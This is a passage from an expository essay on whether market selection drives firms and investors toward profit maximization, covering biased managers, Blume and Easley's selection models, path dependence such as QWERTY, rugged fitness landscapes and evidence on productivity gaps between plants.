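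Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd reached a similar conclusion in 1987. They also found that if firms compete by setting prices, an owner may instead want a manager who cares less about sales, because a manager who keeps prices high encourages rivals to raise theirs.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved much more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, including overconfidence, altruism and spite, a player benefits from having at least a little of the bias in one direction or the other. A small departure from the best choice barely lowers the player's payoff, while the response it causes in others can raise that payoff by much more. If the manager in the example values a sale at an extra 30 cents, the firm produces 4.2 units instead of 4. This would reduce its profit by 4 cents if the rival didn't react, but the rival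 cuts its output from 4 to 3.9, which adds 42 cents. Heifetz and colleagues concluded that if players with higher actual payoffs become more common, the population will not converge on players who simply maximize their payoffs.

This argument depends on rivals knowing what the manager wants. If the rival couldn't tell that the manager valued each sale at an extra $3, it would keep producing 4 units. The manager would then produce 5.5 units and earn $13.75 for the owner, less than the $16 that a profit-maximizing manager would earn. Heifetz and colleagues' general proof assumes that players observe each other's goals perfectly. They showed in one example that the bias can persist when players observe goals with some error, but they had no general result for that case.

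Another objection is that these models consider too few kinds of player. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* discusses a 2007 proof by Dekel and colleagues that, if players can have any goal, no inefficient outcome is stable. Newcomers could behave like everyone else when they meet existing players but cooperate when they meet each other, and so earn more. The proof rules out the result in which both firms earn $11.52, but it does not restore ordinary profit maximization. Two fully cooperating firms would each produce 3 units and earn $18, as a cartel would. But the newcomers would have to recognize each other and follow a more complicated strategy, which may cost them more than they gain.

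A mistake can be profitable if it changes how rivals behave. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) models firms that compete in pairs, each with private information about demand. Some firms overestimate how similar their rivals' information is to their own. They therefore misjudge what rivals are producing and draw the wrong conclusion about how strongly the price responds to output. This leads them to compete more aggressively and earn more than firms with correct beliefs. But if they already know how the price responds, the same mistake makes them earn less.

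He and Libgober also show that such errors generally bring no lasting advantage to someone deciding alone, because there is no rival to influence. A firm in a crowded market is in much the same position because its rivals have little reason to respond to what it does. In Vickers's model with two firms, the owners' choice of managers makes each firm produce 20 percent more than a profit maximizer would, but with a hundred firms the difference is only 1 percent.

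## Does competition settle down once prices respond?

When selection moves capital from one kind of firm to another, it changes how much of each product reaches the market. This changes prices, and with them the profits that were driving the selection. Koopmans warned in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that follows from it in certain circumstances. Nelson and Winter later remarked that the most profitable rule under one set of market conditions may not be the most profitable under another. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote both warnings and build a model of this feedback, which neither Koopmans nor Nelson and Winter had done.

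### Firms that grow only from their own earnings

In Blume and Easley's model, each owner has one firm, which buys inputs one year and sells its output the next. The firm has to pay for its inputs out of past earnings, because nobody can borrow or invest in anyone else's firm. Prices adjust every year so that firms sell all their output. Owners foresee prices correctly and decide how much of their revenue to spend on themselves. Some firms choose the most profitable plan they can afford, while others follow different rules.

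A firm's survival then depends on β × R, where R is the return on an extra dollar invested in the firm and β is its owner's discount factor, which measures how much the owner values next year relative to this year. If one firm's β × R is consistently lower than another's, the first firm's share of capital shrinks to zero.

This supports Friedman under certain conditions. A firm that maximizes profit eventually drives out one that doesn't if their owners are equally patient and have the same technology, the other firm always falls short of maximum profit by at least some fixed percentage, and its returns don't improve as it grows. Patience matters because it determines how much an owner reinvests. A maximizer with a return of 1.10 and a discount factor of 0.92 loses to a rival with a return of 1.08 and a discount factor of 0.95, because return multiplied by discount factor is 1.012 for the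 maximizer and 1.026 for the rival.

A firm that is the only maker of something people need is also an exception. Its price rises without limit as its output shrinks, so it survives no matter how badly its owner runs it.

Such an economy may never settle down, but Blume and Easley also proved that if it does so with every technology still in use, it settles at the textbook competitive equilibrium.

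### Desks and chairs

Their simplest example has two firms and two goods, which could be desks and chairs. From each unit of labor, the first firm makes 1 desk and 0.1 chairs, and the second makes 0.001 desks and 1 chair. Workers supply 100 units of labor a year. Customers want desks and chairs together, so a shortage of either raises its price sharply. In one version,

price of a desk / price of a chair = (chairs made / desks made)⁴

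Both owners save the same fraction of their revenue, so each firm's share of capital next year equals its share of revenue this year. If each starts with half the capital, they make about 50 desks and 55 chairs, and one desk sells for the price of 1.46 chairs. The desk maker earns 61 percent of the revenue, so it has 61 percent of the capital in year 2.

| Year | Desk maker's share of capital | Desks | Chairs | Price of a desk, in chairs |
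|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 55 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 61% | 61 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 39% | 39 | 65 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 84% | 84 | 25 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 36% | 36 | 68 | 13 |
| 6 | 88% | 88 | 21 | 0.003 |
| Equilibrium | 53% | 53 | 52 | 0.90 |

The desk maker begins slightly too small, so desks are scarce and it grows, but it overshoots the equilibrium. Desks are then so cheap that it loses most of what it gained, and the swings get wider. In year 4, consumers are as badly off as if they had about 42 percent fewer desks and 42 percent fewer chairs than in equilibrium.

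The economy's behavior depends on the exponent in the price formula. Below 2.49, the economy settles at the equilibrium. Between 2.49 and 3.22, it alternates between two states forever, and between 3.22 and 3.44, it repeats every four years. The cycle keeps doubling in length as the exponent rises further, until the path becomes chaotic and the desk maker's share varies irregularly between about 20 percent and almost 100 percent.

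Each firm in this example gets as much revenue as it can from the money it has, so the as-if claim about behavior is true of both. The as-if claim about markets is still false, because an economist who assumed a competitive equilibrium of maximizers would wrongly predict a steady 53 desks and 52 chairs.

The example works only if prices respond strongly to quantities. At an exponent of 2.49, a 10 percent fall in the number of desks relative to chairs raises the relative price of desks by 30 percent. That is possible for goods that people use together, but not for desks from competing workshops, since customers can easily switch between them. The example also assumes that goods are not stored and that the desk maker cannot start making chairs. This kind of instability is therefore a more serious problem for claims about a whole economy than for claims about one industry.

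### When the wasteful firms survive

In the desk and chair example, the economy makes the wrong mix of goods but wastes nothing. Blume and Easley's next example has four firms, and two of them, firms 3 and 4, are wasteful. A dollar of inputs split between firms 1 and 2, with 27 cents going to firm 1, produces 0.31 desks and 0.76 chairs. Firm 4 produces only 0.3 desks and 0.7 chairs from the same dollar. Other splits between firms 1 and 2 likewise produce more of both goods than firm 3 does.

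Price swings can still favor the wasteful firms. Suppose a desk sells for $1.90 and a chair for $0.21 one year, and the prices swap the next year. The last two columns show what becomes of $1 if each firm reinvests everything.

| Firm | Desks per $1 of inputs | Chairs per $1 of inputs | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $1.92 | $0.77 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | $0.31 | $0.58 |
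| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | $1.74 | $0.83 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $0.72 | $1.00 |

Firm 1 has an average return of 16 percent a year, compared with about 5 percent for firm 4, but firm 1 shrinks because it loses more in its bad year than it gains in its good year. Firm 4 makes some of each good, which protects it. If firms 1 and 2 merged and kept dividing their money 27 to 73, they would turn $1 into $1.11 over the two years and outgrow every other firm, but as separate firms they have no way to coordinate.

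In Blume and Easley's simulations, firm 4 survived once the exponent in the price formula passed about 2.78. Beyond 8.64, only the two wasteful firms were left. Blume and Easley also let an entrepreneur bring firm 1's technology into an economy with only firms 3 and 4. When prices were sensitive enough, the entrepreneur lost everything, even after starting with a third of all the capital.

An exponent of 8.64 is hard to believe, since a 10 percent shortage would then multiply the relative price by about two and a half. But firm 4 needs an exponent only slightly higher than the 2.71 at which this economy becomes unstable. So wherever price cycles last, selection may keep a firm with wasteful methods because its returns are steady.

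### Would investors stop the cycle?

A capital market is the obvious remedy, because an investor who foresaw the glut of desks in year 2 would move money to the chair maker beforehand. Blume and Easley added such a market and proved that if all investors forecast correctly, the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the start. In the desk and chair example, 53 percent of the capital goes to the desk maker immediately and stays there. Nobody invests in a firm that earns less than the best available return, so such a firm never operates.

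This is the outcome Friedman wanted, but selection does not produce it. Investors never fund the bad firms, so the market has none to remove. The result depends on the assumption that investors know which firms are best, which is a stronger claim about human knowledge than the one about managers that Alchian and Friedman were trying to avoid.

If some investors are wrong, badly run firms can open, and whether these firms survive depends on whether the investors who believe in them keep their wealth. Blume and Easley give an example in which a third firm makes only 80 percent as much as the chair maker from the same inputs. A mistaken investor always puts 12.5 percent of their savings into this firm and the rest into the desk maker. The other investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly. Those forecasts are wrong as long as the mistaken investor has any money,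 and the better-informed investor takes over only if they start with more than 99.94 percent of the wealth. Otherwise, the mistaken investor's share of the wealth ends up moving between about 29 and 62 percent, and the wasteful firm stays in business.

Blume and Easley chose the better-informed investor's behavior to produce this result. That investor expects the same return from both good firms, so they have no reason to prefer one way of splitting their money between them. Other splits would have eliminated the mistaken investor. The example therefore shows that selection among investors can fail, but not how often it does.

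An investor who forecast correctly even while others made mistakes would win in examples like this one. But Blume and Easley doubt that anyone could forecast that well. They imagine a second investor who moves all their money from one firm to another every thirteenth year. To keep forecasting correctly, the first investor would have to know about this habit and shift just enough money the other way.

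### A market that learns like a statistician

If markets are complete, investors do not need to predict each other's habits in this way. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley in 2006 proved that accurate investors in such markets drive out equally patient inaccurate ones. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) explains how this happens.

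Take again the two securities, one paying $1 after a boom and the other $1 after a slump, with booms in 60 percent of years. Two investors have equal wealth, and both divide their savings according to the probabilities they believe in, as the Kelly rule recommends. One knows the true odds, and the other, an optimist, thinks 70 percent of years are booms. The price of the boom security is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, or 65 cents, and the slump security costs the remaining 35 cents. The optimist has 0.5 × 0.70/0.65, or 54 percent, of the wealth after a boom, and 0.5 × 0.30/0.35, or 43 percent, after a slump.

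Wealth moves toward the more accurate investor according to Bayes' rule, exactly as a statistician who began with equal confidence in the two theories would shift confidence toward the better one. But if no investor knows the true odds, the price can only settle on the belief closest to those odds.

Each investor's long-run prospects depend on a survival index:

log β − Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum measures how wrong the investor is. It is zero for the accurate investor and about 0.023 for the optimist, so if they are equally patient, the optimist's wealth typically falls by about 2.3 percent a year relative to the accurate investor's. At that rate, the optimist's share of total wealth would take about 200 years to fall from half to 1 percent, which is nearly as slow as the spread of the better rule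 in the example with growth rates of 10 and 8 percent.

A difference in patience can reverse the outcome. If the accurate investor has a discount factor of 0.95 and the optimist 0.98, the optimist has the higher index and eventually holds all the wealth. The price of the boom security then settles permanently at the wrong level, 70 cents.

The price may never settle if two investors are equally wrong about the odds. Suppose that booms and slumps are equally likely, and that one investor puts the chance of a boom at 40 percent while the other puts it at 60 percent. Neither loses for good. Each will at times hold almost all the wealth, so the price of the boom security will keep moving between about 40 and 60 cents. If an equally patient investor who knew the true odds joined the market, that investor would eventually take the wealth of both, and the price would settle near 50 cents.

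In 1991 Bradford DeLong and three colleagues suggested that overconfident investors can also survive through luck. Most would go broke, but a few would become rich enough to increase the group's total share. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many investors. In any real market, every overconfident investor's share eventually goes to zero, and so does the group's. Their reply is right about the very long run, but a large group could still keep its share for decades, as the workshops that risked everything did.

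### When nobody can bet against the optimist

Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example in which an investor with mistaken beliefs ends up with most of the wealth, which can happen when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot bet on some events. Two investors can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. One investor knows this, but the other always expects the asset to triple their money. The optimist therefore thinks saving is more rewarding and saves three-eighths of their wealth each period, while the informed investor saves a quarter. Both earn the same return, so each period the optimist is left with three-quarters of their earlier wealth and the informed investor with only half. If they start out equal, the informed investor has 40 percent of their combined wealth in the second period and about 2.5 percent in the tenth.

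The informed investor cannot bet that the asset will only double. If there were a security that paid out in that case, the optimist would sell it too cheaply and lose everything. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and an investor would have to be very stubborn not to notice that money has doubled nine times in a row. But the informed investor is doing nothing wrong, and survival is a poor measure of how well an investor chooses when the best choice is to spend the money.

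Markets can also be incomplete because people cannot borrow freely. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) simulated households that need collateral to borrow, and those with incorrect expectations survived.

Such limits may even be desirable. A complete market corrects prices by taking wealth away from people whose beliefs are wrong, who lose nearly all of it in the long run. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare financial systems when people's beliefs differ, and finds that restricting trading is sometimes better.

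### Later limits on the theorems

Economists have since found that accurate beliefs do not always win, even in complete markets. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) proved that selection works if either the economy's total income or investors' aversion to risking a given percentage of their wealth stays within fixed limits. They also showed that the result cannot be extended much further. In other cases, survival depends on how an investor's forecasting errors compare with attitudes to risk. In *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Massari (2013) gave a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's 2006 theorems, which stated a condition under which an investor was supposed to lose everything in a market where people learn and differ in patience.

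If every investor is somewhat wrong, the one who survives may hold a strange belief. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) models investors who use a public signal to estimate how fast the economy is growing. Only one kind of investor survives. In some cases the survivor dismisses the signal as pure noise, although it contains real information, while an investor who trusts it far too much does not survive.

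All these theorems take the true odds as given, but investors' expectations can affect the economy. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman 2020) gives an example with two equally wealthy people, which can be told in terms of booms and slumps. One believes that 60 percent of years are booms, and the other that 60 percent are slumps. The actual chance of a boom is 60 percent if the market as a whole considers a boom at least as likely as a slump, and 40 percent otherwise.

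If the first year is a boom, the believer in booms then has 60 percent of the wealth. Prices now reflect an expectation of booms, which makes booms more likely, and the believer in booms has about a 73 percent chance of eventually taking everything. If the first year is a slump, the other investor is more likely to win. Whichever investor wins, the winner's belief ends up correct. The believer in booms was also correct at the start, because prices then implied that booms and slumps were equally likely, which under this rule gives a boom a 60 percent chance. The other investor's belief was wrong at the start and becomes correct only once that investor holds most of the wealth.

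## Can history leave a worse practice in place?

When investors' expectations affect the economy, a single early boom can decide whose belief comes true. Economists call such a process path dependent because its outcome depends on the starting point or on the order of early events. Practices in an industry can also be path dependent, because a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it or because a firm's practices work well only in certain combinations.

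### When popularity improves a technology

The more people use a machine, the more its makers learn about its faults and the easier it is to find someone who can repair it. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance can then decide which of two technologies an economy ends up with, even if the other is better.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose whichever technology pays them more at that moment. Two kinds of buyer, who prefer different technologies, arrive in random order. Suppose small and large workshops, in equal numbers, are buying saws. With no other users, a small workshop earns $10 a day from saw A and $8 from saw B, while a large one earns $6 from A and $12 from B. Each saw already in use adds 10 cents a day to what the next buyer earns from a saw of the same kind.

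| Saws in use | Small workshop, A | Small workshop, B | Large workshop, A | Large workshop, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $8 | $6 | $12 |
| 200 A, 170 B | $30 | $25 | $26 | $29 |
| 400 A, 330 B | $50 | $41 | $46 | $45 |
| 170 A, 200 B | $27 | $28 | $23 | $32 |

At first, small workshops buy A and large ones buy B, so the gap in users between the two saws changes with each purchase as if by coin toss. Large workshops switch to A if it gets more than 60 users ahead, and small workshops switch to B if it gets more than 20 ahead. After either switch, nobody buys the other saw again. The chance that A wins is about 20/(20 + 60), or one in four. But B is better for the trade as a whole. With the same number of users, each small workshop is $2 a day better off if A wins than if B does, but each large workshop is $6 a day worse off.

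Each workshop buys the saw that earns it more at the time, so none makes a mistake. Once A has won the market, a large workshop that bought B on principle would earn less than its rivals, so market selection would keep A in use even though it is the worse saw.

The result depends on returns that rise with use. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares this case with technologies that become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out. With such technologies, an early lead corrects itself, and the market ends up in the same place whatever the order of events. A small subsidy can still change some buyers' choices there, whereas after lock-in it changes nothing, because the gap between the two technologies keeps growing.

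The worse technology can win even without bad luck. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers are alike. Technology A has a payoff of 10 at first, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B has a payoff of 4 at first, which rises by 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next buyer, and no one ever adopts B, although its payoff would be higher than A's once each had more than 30 users.

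### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in comes from David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, whose typewriter Remington began to manufacture in 1873, rearranged the letters to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1880s there were typewriters without typebars, some with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to write over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing began on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines with the keyboard that typists already knew, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well, since they could change a keyboard cheaply and typists could not easily unlearn the one they knew.

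David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited U.S. Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments supposedly showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better than QWERTY. Their Reason article *Typing Errors* (1996) describes a Navy trial of the keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on it for 83 hours, and their average speed rose by 75 percent, from 32 words a minute to 56. Another 18 had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. But the report did not explain how the Navy chose either group. It also measured the Dvorak typists' improvement from their first test to their last, but the QWERTY typists' improvement from the average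 of their first four tests to the average of their last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured improvement on QWERTY almost in half. They also found that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war and, according to a later researcher, had run the trial himself.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten QWERTY typists trained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day, and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten typists of similar skill who had stayed on QWERTY, and improved more slowly than that group. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His trial is good evidence about experienced typists, but weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should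 learn.

Later estimates give the Dvorak keyboard a small advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards, and they were 4 percent faster on Dvorak. Puffert cites an ergonomist's estimate of about 10 percent. If retraining takes 100 hours and the gain is 4 percent, a typist needs 2,500 hours of typing to make up the lost time, more than a year of full-time work. An employer has little reason to pay for retraining when, as David pointed out, the typist can take the skill to another job. So QWERTY may be slightly worse than Dvorak and still not be worth replacing.

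The two sides also disagree about how QWERTY won. David's explanation is that typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first. Some popular accounts instead credit a single typing contest in 1888, and Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on rival machines were setting records at about the same time. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's explanation.

Neil Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY won on merit. Neighboring typebars were likely to jam, so he counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would use two neighbors in a row. It would happen 158 times with QWERTY, 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. This is strong evidence that the layout was no accident. But the advantage disappeared with the machines that jammed, and QWERTY is still in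 use, so its history explains its survival better than its present merits do.

### Paying people to switch

In Arthur's model, buyers have no foresight and nobody owns the technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory, arguing in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who owned the better technology could profit by paying early buyers to adopt it.

Arthur's example with identical buyers shows how this could work, if the payoffs are in dollars and rise steadily. The owner of B would have to pay the first buyer $6 to choose it over A, the second $5.70, and so on. After 20 buyers and $63 in subsidies, B would be as attractive as A. The owner could then charge each new buyer the difference in payoff and recover the $63 by the 41st buyer. If 100 people already used A, the owner would have to spend about $435 on the first 54 buyers. So it is cheapest to intervene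 early, when people know least about which technology will turn out to be better. Dvorak did own a patent, but by then QWERTY had been the standard for a generation.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people can regret a choice they could not have known was wrong. They doubt that people often stay with a technology when they know of a better one and could switch at a reasonable cost. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that it is circular to assume markets would already have corrected any mistake worth correcting. A change that would benefit everyone if they all made it together may not be profitable for a firm that makes it alone.

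British coal wagons illustrate his point. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalized the railways and the mines after the Second World War. The mines and other users owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry these wagons or compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

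Each railway may have been maximizing its profit under these rules, just as each workshop in the saw example does. Lock-in of this kind is therefore consistent with the claim that firms act as if they maximize profit. But an economist cannot infer from a practice's survival that it is the best one available, and may be unable to predict which practice profit-maximizing firms will use.

### Practices that work only together

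A single firm can also be stuck with a practice it would profit from changing. Suppose a workshop chooses between a low and a high price and between basic and full service. The table shows its yearly profit as a percentage of its capital.

| | Basic service | Full service |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | 6 | 3 |
| High price | 4 | 10 |

A workshop with a low price and basic service earns 6 percent. If it adds full service, the low price doesn't cover the extra cost. If it raises the price instead, customers leave because they get nothing more for their money. An owner who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 6 percent, like Alchian's grasshopper on its rock.

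The owner could raise the price now and improve the service two years later. This would cost 2 percent of capital a year for two years and then bring in an extra 4 percent every year, so it would pay for itself within a year of the second change. But the owner has to know that the combination works, and the workshop has to survive the two years of lower earnings. If lenders close any workshop that earns less than 5 percent, it will close before the second change. Intense competition, which Enke expected to leave only firms near the optimum, would then prevent this workshop from reaching it.

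If some workshops already combine a high price with full service, selection can spread the combination. Suppose these workshops start with half of the industry's capital, the other half earns 6 percent, and everyone reinvests all their profits. Workshops with the better combination would hold 99 percent of the capital after about 125 years.

However, selection can move workshops away from the best combination if they copy single practices from each other. Suppose a tenth of workshops at each service level charge the high price. Those with full service then earn 3.7 percent on average, and those with basic service earn 5.8 percent. Full service will become rarer, even though it is half of the best combination. It earns more on average only when more than a third of workshops charge the high price. Holm and colleagues similarly warn economists who measure selection that a characteristic may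 help firms grow and still not become more common, because of other characteristics that come with it.

### Rugged landscapes

Real firms have many more than two practices. In 1997 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal studied such firms with a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed for genes. In this model, each combination of practices is a point on a landscape, and the height of the point is how well a firm with that combination performs. The workshop above has a landscape with two peaks, one at 6 and one at 10.

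A firm in the model has N practices, each with two settings. Its performance is the average of N contributions:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Each contribution is a random number that depends on the setting of one practice and of K others. If K is zero, a firm can improve each practice separately, and the landscape has a single peak. If K is N − 1, a change to any practice redraws every contribution. A combination is a peak if it is better than all N combinations that differ from it in one practice. In this case, the chance of that is 1/(N + 1). Ten practices give 1,024 combinations, so the landscape has about 93 peaks on average.

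Levinthal's firms mostly changed one practice at a time and kept the change if it helped, though they sometimes tried a drastic reorganization. Poor performers were more likely to fail, and new firms replaced them. The firms converged on the same form from any starting point when their practices did not interact. With interactions, a firm's form at its founding had a lasting effect, because it determined which combination of practices the firm's small changes led to. When the environment changed, firms with few interactions could adapt step by step. Firms with many interactions failed more often, and those that survived usually did so through a successful reorganization. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) explains that more interactions give one badly matched part of a firm more ways to hurt the others.

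The model's random contributions probably make the problem look harder than it is. An owner who raises prices usually has some idea that customers will expect better service, and can plan both changes together. The model is more convincing for large companies, where different departments control different practices and nobody understands all the connections.

### When selection comes too early

In 2007 Levinthal and Hart Posen simulated a population of firms that searched for better practices while the market eliminated some of the firms. They called selection myopic because it acts on current performance. A firm's learning can make its early results a poor guide to its later ones, so selection may remove firms that would have ended up among the best.

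Suppose that 80 of 100 workshops earn a steady 6 percent, while the other 20 are reorganizing and will earn 4 percent for two years and 10 percent after that. If the 20 lowest-earning workshops close in the first year, all the reorganizers are gone and the industry stays at 6 percent. If the only change is that the 20 lowest-earning workshops close in the third year, all the reorganizers survive and the industry averages 7 percent.

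More time does not always help selection favor better firms, because luck can persist. *Evolutionary Logics* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, outstanding results become more likely over time to reflect luck than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. In Carroll and Harrison's 1994 simulations, competition took a very long time to settle down, and weaker strategies often survived if enough organizations had adopted them early.

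In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave another reason why selection may favor firms that are bad at changing. They argued that customers, investors and regulators prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organization needs routines for doing things the same way each time, and these routines also make it slow to change. For example, one workshop might earn 6 percent every year while another experiments and earns 4 percent in half of all years and 10 percent in the rest. The experimenter averages 7 percent, but lenders who demand at least 5 percent every year will close it in its first bad year.

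This counts against the common belief that the most adaptable firms do best. Pontikes and Barnett, also discussed in *Evolutionary Logics*, found that organizations that moved into an area of knowledge only once its value was clear gained less from it in the market than those with a long commitment to it. But if selection favors reliable firms, the surviving firms are unlikely to make two risky changes at once, as the workshop at 6 percent needs to do.

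### Entry, copying and takeovers

A defender of the selection argument can answer that the firm earning 6 percent does not have to change, because others can bring in the better combination. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on entrepreneurs to do this. A new workshop can open with a high price and full service without first going through the combinations that earn 3 or 4 percent. This works when a founder can think of the combination and finance it. With ten interacting practices, founders need some understanding of what they are doing, because if a thousand of them chose at random, there would be only about a 62 percent chance that at least one picked the best of the 1,024 combinations.

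Entry is harder when customers want what other customers have, but it is still possible. As Liebowitz and Margolis point out in Reason, computer users moved from the operating system CP/M to DOS and then to Windows. They could keep their old hardware when they switched to Windows, whereas switching to a Mac would have meant replacing it.

Once a successful firm exists, others can avoid the problems of copying single practices by copying its whole business model. This works best when the model is simple and visible. A rival with a 90 percent chance of copying each of ten practices correctly has only a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right. When the practices interact strongly, one mistake may leave the rival worse off than before.

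A takeover can help when the owner lacks knowledge or patience. Suppose a workshop with $1 million of capital earns 6 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. The workshop is worth $1.2 million if nothing changes, but about $1.9 million to a buyer who knows the better combination, even if profit first falls to 4 percent for two years. But the buyer must be able to afford two years of lower profit and to change both practices. Reorganizing a firm can also revive the conflicts that its routines had settled.

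Buying one firm does little to fix incompatibility between firms, because the buyer would need to control much of the network. Six railway gauges were in wide use in North America by the 1870s. Puffert attributes the move to a single gauge partly to interregional railway systems, which brought many lines under common control as they formed, and partly to cooperation among independent railways. Spain has a different gauge from France, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred conversion.

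## How strongly do real markets select among firms?

If entry, copying and takeovers spread good practices quickly, firms that make the same product should end up about equally efficient. Economists can now check this against records of individual plants and firms, and they have found large efficiency gaps even within narrow industries.

### Unequal plants in the same industry

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reviews the evidence on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor, machinery and materials used. In the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five in China and India.

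The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) covers 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. It compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity, so the extremes don't affect the comparison. The table shows how many times as productive the 75th-percentile plant was in the average industry.

| Measure | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, every plant counted equally | 2.3 | 2.6 |
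| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours worked | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Total factor productivity, every plant counted equally | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Total factor productivity, plants weighted by inputs | 1.6 | 1.6 |

None of these gaps narrowed in 34 years of competition. They are about as wide when large plants are given more weight, so tiny workshops don't explain them.

The most and least productive plants change over time. According to Syverson, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, only 8 to 33 percent of a gap would remain after five years. New gaps must therefore open about as fast as old ones close, though errors in measuring productivity probably make this turnover look faster than it is.

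Despite these gaps, the weaker firms may still be maximizing profit. A workshop with old saws, for example, may be doing as well as anyone could with them. Wide gaps also don't necessarily mean that selection is weak. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) finds that British sectors with stronger economies of scale have fewer firms and a wider gap between the average firm and those near the bottom. In its model, a wider gap is a sign of stronger selection. To find out what markets reward, economists have to look at which firms close and which grow.

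### Efficient plants and popular plants

Most productivity figures measure output by revenue, so a firm can look more efficient just because it charges more. Suppose two workshops use the same labor, wood and machines. One makes 12 desks and sells them for $50 each, while the other makes 10 and sells them for $66 each. The second workshop takes in $660 instead of $600, so it appears 10 percent more productive even though it makes fewer desks.

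Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying 11 fairly uniform products, such as sugar and ready-mixed concrete, for which they had data on quantities as well as revenue. Plants that were more efficient in physical terms charged lower prices, while plants with stronger demand charged higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive. Earlier studies had data only on revenue, so they mixed the two effects on survival together and underestimated both.

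Foster and her colleagues also found that differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in efficiency. This fits Alchian's account, in which firms survive by making a profit, however they make it. But it also makes a firm's survival weaker evidence that the firm is well managed. A concrete plant with no rival nearby can charge enough to cover high costs and outlast a better-run plant that has to compete for every customer.

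Exit does remove many of the worst firms. More productive businesses are more likely to survive, a finding that Syverson describes as almost independent of country, period and industry. Turnover is fastest among young firms. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues cite evidence in *Corporate performances and market selection* that about half of new firms close within five years.

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative sample of independent American businesses founded in 2004 for their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival. Profitability had no significant effect, which is surprising if firms close because of losses. One possible reason is that a new firm's accounts are a poor guide to its prospects, since a promising firm may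 lose money while it builds up its business, and the owner of a hopeless one may put off closing it.

### Do better firms grow faster?

Friedman's argument also needs the better of two surviving firms to grow faster. Economists often test this by dividing the change in an industry's productivity into two parts:

change in productivity = Σ (average share × change in firm's productivity) + Σ (change in share × firm's average productivity)

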